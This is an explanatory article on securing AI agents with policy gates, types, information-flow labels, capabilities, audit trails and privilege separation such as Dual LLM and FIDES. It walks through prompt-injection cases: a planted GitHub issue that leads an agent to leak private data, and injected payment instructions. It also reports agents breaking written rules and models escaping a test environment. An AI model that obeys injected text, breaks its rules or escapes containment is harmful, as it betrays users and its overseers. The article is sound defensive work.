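# Building AI systems to comply with rules: typed data flows, capability boundaries and audit trails

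## Agents, compliance rules and the tools for enforcing them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, which are functions that read data or act on the world, for example by searching a mailbox, editing a file or sending a payment. Organisations that deploy agents usually have written rules for what the agents may do. *NOMOS* (2026), a paper on turning such rules into automatic checks, gives typical examples: an agent may pay only known counterparties, may not change a basic-economy booking, and must get the user's confirmation before doing anything destructive.

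A rule like that usually goes in the prompt, the text the model reads before it starts work, where it depends on the model to follow it. It can also go in the ordinary software around the model, which can block a forbidden action whatever the model decides. Computer security has half a century of techniques for enforcing rules in software, and researchers are now adapting them to agents. Programmers can restrict what values a function accepts (types), mark data with its origin or permitted readers (labels), grant permissions that nobody can forge (capabilities) and keep records that someone else can check later (audit trails).

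### The agent loop and prompt injection

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes the loop an LLM agent runs. The developer writes a system prompt that lists the available tools, and the user adds a request. An ordinary program, the harness, sends both to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as `pay(supplier, amount)`. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the text so far (the agent's context) and sends the whole context back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

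The model has no direct access to the mailbox or the bank. It writes a request as text and the harness acts on it, so ordinary code can refuse the request before it is carried out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and is organised around this checkpoint. It treats the model's choice to call a tool as a proposal that the system around the model must authorise or refuse.

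The same loop is open to attack because whatever the tools return goes into the same context as the developer's rules and the user's request. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. Anyone who can get the agent to read an email or web page can therefore plant instructions in it, which the model may follow. This attack is called prompt injection. Kim and colleagues compare it with code injection, an older attack in which a program runs an intruder's data as if it were code. Processors can defend against code injection by treating regions of memory as non-executable, but a model's context has no such regions, so every word in it can affect what the model writes next.

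Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated the attack on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in public and private repositories. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers posted one that contained instructions. When the user asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look through the open issues, the agent read the planted one, fetched data from the user's private repositories and published it, including a salary. The agent had legitimate access to both kinds of repository, so the attack needed no bug in GitHub's server. The attacker only had to get the agent to move data from one to the other. GitHub (2025) later began scanning tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens, which blocks a common kind of leak but wouldn't catch a salary.

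Attacks like this are still current. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. A month later, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing their own injection tools.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose that a small firm gives an agent its supplier payments, a job that Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, gave to a team of agents in a published experiment. The agent reads emails from suppliers, matches each invoice to an order in the firm's records, and pays. It must obey three rules:

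- The payee rule: text in an email may not choose who receives the money.
- The approval rule: only approved payments go out.
- The recording rule: every payment leaves a record.

The payee rule can be broken in two ways. An email may contain an injected instruction, for example to disregard the orders and send the balance to a new account. Or it may contain no instruction, only an invoice with the wrong bank details, which the agent copies into the payment. Kim and colleagues call this second case data injection. In their example, an agent looks up an installation guide for a user, finds a fake one and runs the commands in it. A filter for suspicious instructions would not catch such an invoice. The payee rule covers both cases because in both the email has chosen the payee.

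### Why a rule in the prompt is not enforcement

The easiest way to impose the three rules is to write them into the system prompt. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" policy and recommends against it wherever a hard mechanism is available.

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) found that giving a model the policy in its prompt sharply reduced violations, but attacks still succeeded 14.8% of the time. That is far too often for a system that moves money. The general reason, according to Kim and colleagues, is that instructions and extra training change how likely a model is to do something but don't make it impossible.

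Agents also break rules when no one is attacking them. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave twelve models realistic office tasks and counted violations of written rules. On average, the agents broke 4.7% of the rules stated by the user and 32.2% of those written in documents. When the prompt told them to persist with the task, the figures rose to 8.5% and 43.6%. Without that instruction, six of the models broke document rules in 50 to 66% of cases and the other six in 0.5 to 6.2%. A firm can therefore greatly reduce violations by picking a good model, but it has to measure again whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the place where the rule is written.

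AgentDojo, the standard test for prompt injection, gives an agent 97 tasks in four simulated settings (office work, Slack, travel and banking). It plants attackers' goals in the data that the agent's tools return, for 629 security cases in all. One program checks whether the agent finished the user's task and another checks whether the attack succeeded, so a defence gets separate scores for usefulness and security.

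*Render Before Reading* (2026) reports AgentDojo trials in which no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt, partly because the model often put off payments whose details were unclear. When the researchers replaced the prompt with one that told the agent to proceed without asking, it became less cautious, so some of the protection had depended on the prompt's wording. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) examined five benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and found that all of them use template attacks that are not tailored to the task. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks, but a model's resistance to the template attacks is weak evidence that it would resist adaptive ones.

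Even if each attempt at an attack is unlikely to succeed, repeated attempts can make a success likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, that is 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since a text that failed once will probably fail again, but an attacker can reword the text and send another email for free.

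The rule can instead go in the payment function. Before it contacts the bank, the function looks up the payee in the firm's supplier table and the payment in its table of approvals, and returns an error if either is missing. The function never reads the email, so the email's text cannot make it skip these checks. *NOMOS* builds a gate of this kind, which allows or blocks each tool call in microseconds without calling a model.

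The check has to be a fixed program, since putting it outside the agent is not enough. When *AgentPolicyForge* used three other models as external guards, without further training, forbidden calls still got past them at rates between 10.5% and 16.6%. The check also needs true facts from a source other than the model. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes calls that break a rule although nothing in the agent's context reveals it, for instance because the tools never returned the attribute on which the rule depends. Whether someone has approved invoice 4471 is such an attribute. A field `approved = true` filled in by the model is not evidence of approval, so the gate in *NOMOS* takes its facts only from real tool results and from what the user typed.

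### Types, labels and policy checks

The gate just described is a policy check, a program outside the model that allows or denies each tool call by fixed rules. It suits the approval rule, which can be checked with a lookup. It works only if no payment can bypass it. If the agent also has a general-purpose web tool and the bank's password, the check on `pay` protects very little.

A type is a restriction on what a value can be or what a piece of code can do, declared in the code and checked by a program. For the payee rule, the programmer can declare that `pay` accepts only a supplier number from the firm's own table. An account number copied from an email then has the wrong type, and the call fails before any money moves. This takes little work and stops the crudest fraud, but an email can still lead the agent to pay supplier 12 when the order came from supplier 15, because both are valid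 numbers.

Labels can close that gap. A label is a mark on a piece of data that records how far its source deserves trust (an integrity label) or who may read it (a confidentiality label). Carrying the labels along as a program combines data, and blocking the flows that a policy forbids, is information-flow control. In 1976 Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave it the mathematical form that it still has. Her model has a set of classes, a relation A → B, which means that information in class A may flow into class B, and an operator ⊕ that gives the class of a combination. If a program computes a value from inputs *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and stores it in *b*, the model requires

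class(*a*₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(*a*ₙ) → class(*b*).

The payment agent needs only two classes of data, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Trusted data may flow anywhere, untrusted data may not flow into a trusted destination, and any mixture of the two is untrusted (T ⊕ U = U). The payee field is a trusted destination, so a payee that comes only from the firm's order records, which are trusted, is allowed (T → T). If an email contributed anything to the payee, the payee is untrusted and the payment stops, because U → T is not allowed.

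Denning also saw that information moves through decisions, not just through copying. In her example, `if a = 0 then b := 0`, *b* starts out nonzero. Afterwards, anyone who looks at *b* can tell whether *a* was zero, even if the assignment never ran. The same problem arises when the payment agent follows the rule "if the email mentions Northgate, pay supplier 12, otherwise pay supplier 15". Both numbers come from the trusted table, but the email's content determines which supplier is paid. A sound system must therefore label the choice too. With a language model, this quickly becomes too restrictive, because any word in the context may have influenced the output. Once the model has read one email, the only safe label for everything it writes afterwards is "untrusted", and the agent can no longer pay anyone. Much of the design work in this field aims to avoid that outcome.

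Confidentiality labels would have caught the GitHub leak. Denning criticized the access controls of the 1970s for governing each access separately and ignoring the paths that information could take through several accesses. The GitHub agent was allowed to read private repositories and write to public ones, and the harm came from information flowing from the private repositories to the public ones.

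### Capabilities and the confused deputy

A capability is an unforgeable reference to a resource together with the right to use it. The term does not refer here to a model's skill. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced it in 1966 in a design for computers that run many programs at once. The field still uses the vocabulary and design principles of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The tutorial defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" and compares it with the more familiar access control list, which belongs to an object and lists who may use it.

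One scheme stores permissions with the object and the other with the user. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows why the difference matters with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, where Hardy had worked. Customers could run a compiler there and give it the name of a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to that directory, which also held the billing records. One day a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there. It did, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

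Every check in that story worked as designed. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler held authority from two sources, its operators and its customer, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for which file. He noted that banning output to that directory would break legitimate uses, and that a list of sensitive files would need updating with every new one. The engineers added a way for the compiler to switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Capabilities avoid this form of the problem because the customer hands over a capability for the output file instead of typing a name, and a customer who has no right to the billing file has no such capability to hand over. Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this property "no designation without authority" in *Capability Myths Demolished*. They argue that access lists cannot have it because programs that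 rely on them must refer to files by name, and anyone who knows a name can use it.

The payment agent is a deputy in Hardy's sense because it holds the firm's authority to pay and takes suggestions from strangers about whom to pay. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy because outside content can direct how the agent uses the user's authority. An access list at the bank would let the fraudulent payment through because the agent is allowed to make payments. Under a capability design, the order system could issue a capability to pay one supplier for one order. An email can contain a name or an account number, but not the capability needed to make a payment.

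Capabilities also make it practical to apply least privilege, the principle that each component should have only the authority its task needs. For example, the component that reads email can run without the capability to make payments.

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of a program that is free of confused deputy attacks. They proved that access control offers no defence against these attacks and that capabilities stop many but not all of them. Capabilities fail when the attacker never names the target and only influences what the deputy does with capabilities it already holds. An agent with capabilities to pay suppliers 12 and 15 is open to this kind of attack. Rajani and colleagues found restrictions under which capabilities are enough, but concluded that a language with those restrictions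 would be useless for almost any practical purpose. In their proofs, tracking where each value came from, a method closely related to Denning's labels, did prevent the attacks. A careful designer would therefore use both capabilities and this tracking to enforce the payee rule.

### Audit trails, trust and proof

The recording rule calls for an audit trail, a record of actions and approvals that someone else can check later. Its usefulness depends on log integrity, which means that nobody has changed the entries since the system wrote them, and log completeness, which means that the system recorded every relevant event. If some path to the bank skips the logging code, a payment may be missing from the log even if every entry is genuine. To make the log more complete, the payment function can write its entry before paying and refuse to pay if the write fails.

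The entry must also contain enough information to trace the action. Surapani and colleagues define an audit failure as an action that nobody can trace back to a responsible human, a policy, a permitted scope and a decision. An entry reading only "Paid £4,000 to supplier 12" doesn't make the payment traceable in this way, though adding the approver and the order brings it much closer. EU law also requires logging for some AI systems.

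All these mechanisms depend on other software. The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For the approval rule, it includes the payment function, the approvals table, the database that stores the table, the operating system and the hardware. The whole approach is meant to keep the language model out of this set, but the remaining components can be very numerous, and they can fail. Alhindi cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through a flaw in a proxy, the program that was the environment's only way out.

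Formal verification addresses bugs of that kind with a machine-checked proof that a program or design meets its specification, an exact statement of what the component must do. Unlike tests, which cover only the cases someone thought to try, a proof covers every case within its assumptions. The specification for the approval rule might require that every payment the function sends has an approval for the same payee and amount, and that no earlier payment has used that approval. Without the second requirement, which is easy to forget, a program that pays the same approved invoice twice could still be proved to meet the specification.

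### Written rules, safety and law

An agent can obey all three rules and still lose the firm's money. Suppose a real supplier sends an inflated invoice and an employee approves it. The payee comes from the firm's own records, the approval exists and the log is complete. Alhindi notes the same limit for capabilities, which determine which functions an agent may call but not whether a particular call is right. The firm can also break the law while the agent obeys all three rules, for example if sanctions law forbids paying that supplier.

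Strict enforcement can make a badly written rule worse. A person will usually stop and ask when a rule leads to an absurd result, but *NOMOS* warns that an enforcement layer without judgment will carry out a policy's defects exactly as written.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. The agent must follow a written policy while a second model plays the customer. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act, for example by switching off airplane mode on a phone. Scoring depends mainly on the outcome, and in the telecom tasks it depends only on whether the final state is right, such as whether the phone is back online. An agent could therefore skip a step of the policy and still pass. A high score shows that the agent gets the job done under a policy, but it doesn't measure how often the agent violates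 that policy.

Some rules are too vague for a program to check. A program can test "Pay only suppliers in the table" exactly, but it can't test "Query any invoice that looks unusual" until somebody defines "unusual", for example as an amount more than 20% above the order. *From Alignment to Access Control* therefore recommends hard enforcement for rules with a concrete definition. Vague rules stay in the prompt or go to a person, and the model or the person will sometimes misapply them.

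## Type-directed privilege separation, which replaces text with numbers and fixed choices

If a model can no longer be trusted to make payments after reading an untrusted email, a designer can split the agent into two models, one that reads the email and one that chooses the actions without reading it. The second model still needs enough information about the email to do its job. In *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) propose giving it only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. They call this type-directed privilege separation.

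### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023) had already proposed splitting an assistant into two language models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The privileged model takes the user's request and calls the tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, runs both models and stores their results.

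When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email, stores it as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller sends the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2` and returns only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then writes a reply containing `$VAR2`, and the controller replaces the name with the summary when it displays the reply to the user. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model, which has access to the tools. Jacob and colleagues call values like `$VAR2` opaque variables.

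*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses the case where the privileged side follows a fixed plan. An injection then cannot add a tool call. It can only make one of the quarantined model's answers wrong, and the plan then uses that answer.

Many tasks have no fixed plan because the next action depends on the content of the text. The main example in Jacob and colleagues is an agent that fixes bugs in a public code repository, working from untrusted bug reports. Under the Dual LLM pattern, the privileged model would be told that `$VAR1` holds a bug report but would not receive the report's contents, so it could not identify the broken file or the fault in it. If the quarantined model could edit the code instead, an attacker who took over that model could also edit the code.

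### What the quarantined agent may hand over

Willison had already allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. Jacob and colleagues describe the pattern as letting no information through at all, which is stricter than Willison's version, but they take the exception much further. Their quarantined agent may hand over four types of value:

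- integers
- floats, which are numbers with a fractional part
- booleans, which are true or false
- enums, which are choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance

The quarantined agent may combine numbers and fixed choices into records and lists. It can still send free text as an opaque variable. The privileged agent can send anything to the quarantined agent, since the quarantined agent has no power to act on it.

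In the bug-fixing agent, the quarantined half reads the report and searches a read-only copy of the code for the fault. It hands over line numbers and the file's position in a sorted list of the repository's files. The design also defines 52 bug categories, such as "race condition" and "off-by-one bug", and eight roles for a region of code, such as a test that probably covers the fault. A small Python program checks this output and looks up the file's path. The privileged half then opens the file, writes a fix and runs the tests, all without seeing the report.

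### Three test applications

Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each with and without the defence. The shopping agent works in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products, and has 500 purchase requests to fulfil. WebShop has no product reviews, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some. They added a fake alert to one review of the right product, with a claim that the product was a banned substance and an instruction to leave the page. In the defended version, the quarantined model turns each review into two integers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged agent uses the medians of these integers and the number of reviews.

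The calendar agent is tested on 100 simulated pairs of people. In each pair, it arranges meetings by email for one person, the user, and the other person is an attacker who asks for the user's whole calendar. Every calendar event contains a secret code, so a program can detect a leak. In the defended version, the quarantined agent reads the emails and passes on a list of time slots. It stores the meeting description as an opaque variable, which ordinary code later pastes into the calendar entry.

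The bug-fixing agent works on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real GitHub issues with tests that check each fix. The researchers left out issues that asked for new features. Their attack was a sentence, added to the issue, that asked the agent to create an unrelated file.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Attacks succeeding, defended |
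|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence caused no measurable loss of performance in the shopping and calendar agents, whose results differed by only three purchases in 500 and one pair in 100. But the shopping agent performed poorly even without the defence, so its result is weak evidence about how a competent one would fare. The bug-fixing agent fixed about a third fewer bugs with the defence. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to how much fixing a real bug depends on the issue's wording, and they expect stronger models to do better.

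The zeros in the last column follow almost directly from the design. Each attack was a fixed text telling an agent to do something, and in the defended versions no model that could do it read the text. No attack was written to make the quarantined model return false values of the right type. The experiments are therefore more informative about the defence's drawbacks than about its strength.

### How much a typed value can carry

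A long enough integer can encode a whole paragraph, including an injected command, because computers store text as numbers. Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer cannot contain such a command because a command needs free text, but this holds only for small integers. Even a list of small integers can spell out a command. In ASCII, a standard code for characters, the list 68, 69, 76, 69, 84, 69 spells DELETE, and each entry could pass as a line number. The privileged model probably wouldn't decode such numbers, since its task doesn't require it to, but the method is meant to provide a guarantee.

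The guarantee needs a limit on the number of possible values. *Trident* (2026), a later design for agents with a quarantined reader, uses the standard measure of capacity, which is log₂ *N* bits for a field with *N* possible values. If both review scores are integers from 0 to 10, there are 121 combinations, so together the scores can carry about 6.9 bits, slightly less than the seven bits in one ASCII character. An integer without a set range has no limit on how much it can carry. A 64-bit float can carry up to 64 bits, enough for nine ASCII characters.

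The amount of information an attacker can send grows with the number of values the privileged model sees. Ten fake reviews can carry 69 bits if the model sees every pair of scores. If ordinary code computes the medians first, the model sees at most 21 × 21 = 441 combinations, because a median can also fall halfway between two scores. The medians therefore carry at most about 8.8 bits, however many reviews the attacker posts, plus any information carried by the number of reviews.

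The bug-fixing record can hold more information. In a repository of 2,000 files with up to 1,000 lines each, choosing a file takes 11 bits and choosing a line takes 10. The 52 categories add 5.7 bits and the eight roles add 3, so one location can carry about 30 bits. An unlimited list of locations could carry any amount, so the lists have to be short.

Information can also leak outside the fields. The length of a list, the order of its entries, a missing optional field and a failed query can depend on the attacker's text, and *Trident* either counts them or hides them. *L3M* (2026) describes a much narrower reader for bug reports, which must answer with one of three words. Each call can therefore leak at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, provided its timing and failures reveal nothing more.

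### Enforcing the types

Developers usually get typed answers from a model through structured outputs, a feature of commercial model services. The developer supplies a schema that lists the fields and their types, and the service restricts what the model can write at each step so that the reply fits the schema. Developers mostly use the feature to avoid replies that their programs can't parse. It has gaps as a security boundary, and these differ between providers.

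According to Anthropic's documentation, *Structured outputs*, the service doesn't support minimum and maximum values or a maximum list length. A reply may also break the schema if the model refuses the request or runs out of space, and the capitalisation of an enum value may differ from the developer's list. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* lists numeric ranges and list lengths as supported, except in fine-tuned models. OpenAI's service returns a refusal as text in a separate field. Both services allow string fields in a schema, and a string can carry an injection even when the reply matches the schema.

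So the harness has to check every reply itself. It should test each number against its range, limit the length of each list, and match each choice against the developer's list, then pass on its own copy of the matching entry. When a check fails, it should send the privileged agent a fixed failure code. If it forwards the refusal or the error message instead, it may let untrusted text through, since error messages often quote the text that caused them. Willison worried that one mistake of this kind would waste all the other work.

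### False answers of the right type

Information can be false even when it fits the schema perfectly. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could mislead the quarantined agent into passing on false information. They regard this as distinct from prompt injection, but the harm can be similar. A false bug report could point the bug-fixing agent to a correct line of password-checking code and categorize the bug as "incorrect conditional logic or predicate". The privileged agent might then "fix" the line and weaken the check, and only a good test would catch the mistake. Using medians gives the shopping agent some protection, but not if the attacker controls most of a product's reviews.

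For the payment agent, the quarantined model could read an invoice and return the matching order from a list of 40 open orders, or "none". Its answer has 41 possible values, or about 5.4 bits of information. As with a typed supplier number, the email can still influence which existing supplier gets paid, so types alone do not satisfy the payee rule. They limit fraud to payments the firm might have made anyway, and the approval check can limit it further.

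*Trident* sets a numerical limit on this remaining influence. Its planner, the model that chooses actions, receives information about untrusted text only through bounded answers and success or failure messages. An ordinary program limits the answers to a total of β bits and the messages to a total of σ bits. A machine-checked proof shows that an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) different courses of action when the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and all randomness are held fixed.

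The number of bits limits how many outcomes the attacker can choose from, but not how harmful they are. On tasks whose plan depended on untrusted text, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for the answers, depending on the model. Even 19 bits allow more than 500,000 outcomes, and a single bit is enough to select a harmful action if the policy permits it. In the main experiments, the researchers set the budgets too high to stop anything, so the protection came from withholding the text, checking each call against a policy and asking the user for approval. When every approval request was granted, 3.4 to 4.8% of attacks on these tasks succeeded. None succeeded when the researchers assumed the most careful possible user, who rejected every request that showed the attacker's call.

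### Tasks that need the text itself

Opaque variables are enough when text only has to pass through the agent, as a summary or a meeting description does. The method fails when the model that acts must understand the text. For example, a request for a new software feature can't be reduced to a list of categories, because the description is the specification. An instruction like "do what Jane's email says" is even harder to handle. *Trident* points out that no policy can always tell the user's intent from an attacker's in this case, because the user has left the whole decision to the email.

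Some tasks fall between these cases because the user sets the topic but the text determines which actions to take, such as handling a caterer's requests after an event. *Trident* completed only 22 to 41% of attacked runs on 18 tasks of this kind. However, the planner's inability to see the text may not be the main cause. The researchers read the records of 48 failed runs from the whole benchmark, and only one failed because the planner needed text it could not see. In most of the others, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, or the quarantined model answered incorrectly.

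Designing the typed record also takes work. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to settle on one for the bug-fixing agent, and a different task needs a different record. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) drops the types for this reason. Its quarantined agent follows what the privileged agent has done so far and sends it short hints in plain text. Hu and colleagues report that this stops injections and lets the system complete more tasks than stricter forms of separation do.

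A hint of 100 ordinary characters can carry about 650 bits, more than enough for a command to delete a folder. Hu and colleagues rely on their observation that attacks on the strongest models need long texts, and they add a detector that screens each hint. Their defence therefore depends on how each model responds to short injections.

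## FIDES, which labels data by source and permitted readers

Typed answers and short hints limit what the acting model may learn about untrusted text, whereas FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) limits what the agent may do after learning it. FIDES attaches a label to everything the agent reads, and an ordinary program checks the labels before each tool call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues developed the system at Microsoft and described it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

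### Two lattices of labels

The labels in FIDES form a lattice, which is Denning's model in modern notation. FIDES writes her "may flow into" arrow as an order, ⊑, and her combining operator as the join, ⊔. The join of two labels is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

FIDES uses one lattice for integrity and another for confidentiality. The integrity lattice has the two labels from the payment example, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U and T ⊔ U = U. The simplest confidentiality lattice also has two labels, public and secret, but FIDES can use sets of permitted readers instead. Suppose that A, B and C may read one document and that B, C and D may read another. A text that draws on both documents then gets the label

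{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

Only B and C may read the combination, because A may not see the second document and D may not see the first. The join of two reader sets is their intersection, so combining data can remove readers but never add them. A full label is a pair such as (U, {B, C}), and FIDES joins the two halves separately.

### One task through the labelled loop

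Costa and colleagues explain the system with an agent that summarises emails and sends the summary over Slack. Suppose that B asks the agent to summarise two emails and send the summary to C. A, B and C may read the first email, and B, C and D may read the second. Both emails are untrusted because strangers wrote them.

The run starts with the developer's prompt and B's request, which FIDES treats as trusted and public. The model generates a call to read the emails. Reading has no outside effect that a policy needs to prevent, so the harness runs the tool, and the result has the label (U, {B, C}).

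A basic agent would now add the emails to its context, which would give the label (U, {B, C}) to the context and to everything the model wrote afterwards. Researchers call this tainting the context. When the model asks to send the summary, the harness can apply two policies:

- Trusted action: the model must have decided on the call in a trusted context, and any argument that needs to be trusted must be.
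- Permitted readers: everyone who will receive the data must be allowed to read it.

The summary passes the permitted-readers policy, since C is in {B, C}, but the call fails the trusted-action policy. Every later consequential call in the run will also fail the trusted-action policy, even if it is unrelated to the emails.

FIDES avoids this by hiding the emails in opaque variables, as the Dual LLM pattern does, but more selectively. Before it adds a tool result to the context, it compares each field's label with the context's label. If a field would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the field and its label in a variable. Other fields stay visible.

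The task still requires a summary, so the model has a quarantined model summarise the hidden emails, and FIDES stores the result in a second variable. The summary's label is again (U, {B, C}), because summarising a text doesn't make it more trustworthy. The model then issues a call to send the second variable to C.

In this call, the decision to send and the choice of C as recipient are now trusted because they depend only on B's request, while the message is labeled (U, {B, C}). A policy that requires a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message would allow the summary to go out. An injection could still corrupt the summary, but it couldn't change who receives it.

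If B had asked for the summary to go to D, the message would fail one policy, because D may not read the first email, but pass the other, because B chose D in a trusted context. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues allowed most tools that send data to run if the call satisfied either policy. This arrangement, a form of robust declassification, lets users share confidential data on purpose but prevents an attacker from making the agent share it. A firm that doesn't want its staff to make such exceptions can require both policies, which would block the message to D.

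### Types in the label

Hiding text is not enough when the next action depends on it. In another example from the paper, the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, to create a calendar event. The model that plans the actions needs a yes-or-no answer about whether there is a request. It can get one from the quarantined model and open the variable that holds it, but the answer is untrusted, so opening it would taint the context.

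FIDES therefore adds a type to the label. The types form a lattice of their own, ordered by how much information they can carry:

boolean ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ string.

If the emails are public, the yes-or-no answer has the label ((U, public), boolean), while a free-text answer would have ((U, public), string). A policy can allow the calendar call after the planner reads the boolean but refuse it after the planner reads the string, because the boolean gives the attacker only one bit of influence. Another query puts the meeting's details in a variable, which goes to the calendar tool without passing through the planner's context.

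Endorsement means accepting untrusted data as if it were trusted. Declassification is the equivalent for confidentiality and lets more people read the data. Both are deliberate exceptions to the flow rules, so the guarantee depends on the judgment behind them. The type labels leave a gap here because they don't count bits. The join of two booleans is still a boolean, so the label is the same after twenty yes-or-no answers as after one, although an attacker may have chosen all 20 bits. *Trident*'s running budget addresses this. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) instead limits each exception by destination. If trusted code has checked a file path taken from an untrusted log, the path may fill one particular field of a tool call, but it may not choose the tool or count as an approval.

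### Explicit secrecy

The formal guarantee in Costa and colleagues is a confidentiality property, explicit secrecy. Take all the data that the tools can read or change, and mark each item as public or secret. Two states of this data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, are low-equivalent, written *d*₁ =ʟ *d*₂, if they agree on every public item. A run makes a series of tool calls, and the function *g* describes what those calls do to the data. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every complete or partial run from any *d*₁, and for every *d*₂,

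*d*₁ =ʟ *d*₂ implies *g*(*d*₁) =ʟ *g*(*d*₂).

In other words, if the secrets change but the calls stay the same, the public data must stay the same. A tool call that copies a secret file to a public page breaks this rule, because changing the file would change the page. The definition holds the arguments of each call fixed, so by itself it doesn't prevent the model from reading a secret and then typing it into a message. The labels and the permitted-readers policy have to prevent that.

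The definition does not cover how secrets affect which calls the agent makes. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file about a merger and refreshes the firm's public website only if the merger is going ahead. The refresh tool takes no text, so nothing from the file reaches the website. The call sequences "read, then refresh" and "read" each have the same public effect whatever the file contains, so both runs satisfy explicit secrecy. Yet anyone who sees the website refresh can infer that the merger is going ahead. This is the flow through decisions that Denning described. The FIDES model also leaves out what an observer may learn from timing or the size of network messages.

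Non-interference is the stronger property that would rule out the merger leak. It requires the public outcome to be the same whatever the secrets are, even when the secrets change the agent's decisions. Since any word in the context might affect the next decision, enforcing it would amount to banning every call that may change public data after any call that may read a secret. An assistant that had read one confidential calendar entry could no longer post the canteen menu. So Costa and colleagues settled for explicit secrecy, and they note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a tool that tracks private data on phones, take the same approach.

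### The AgentDojo results of 2025

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025 with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. In the attack tests, which used GPT-4o, the attacker knew the agent's tools and planted instructions to call them in a certain order. With the policy checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES, whose planner could still open a hidden variable and follow instructions inside it. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. These counts leave out some cases AgentDojo scored as successes, such as calls the checks had blocked and a calendar event with no participants.

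The zeros depend heavily on how the data was labelled. AgentDojo comes without labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the suite used it. A firm has no list of the attacks it will face, so it must decide for itself which sources to trust.

The percentage of tasks the agents could still complete is the more informative result. The table gives this percentage when nobody attacked them, averaged over AgentDojo's four settings.

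| Agent | GPT-4o, checks off | GPT-4o, checks on | o1, checks off | o1, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.3% | 41.9% | 84.0% | 44.4% |
| FIDES | 60.6% | 50.0% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. With the checks off, it completed 6.3 points fewer with o1 and 23.7 points fewer with GPT-4o, which often confused variables. Hiding data therefore reduces task completion only slightly if the model is good at working with variables.

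The drop in completed tasks is larger when a firm moves from an unprotected agent to FIDES with its checks on. With o1, the completion rate falls from 84.0% to 60.8%. Some of this drop is intended, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trusted-action policy forbids.

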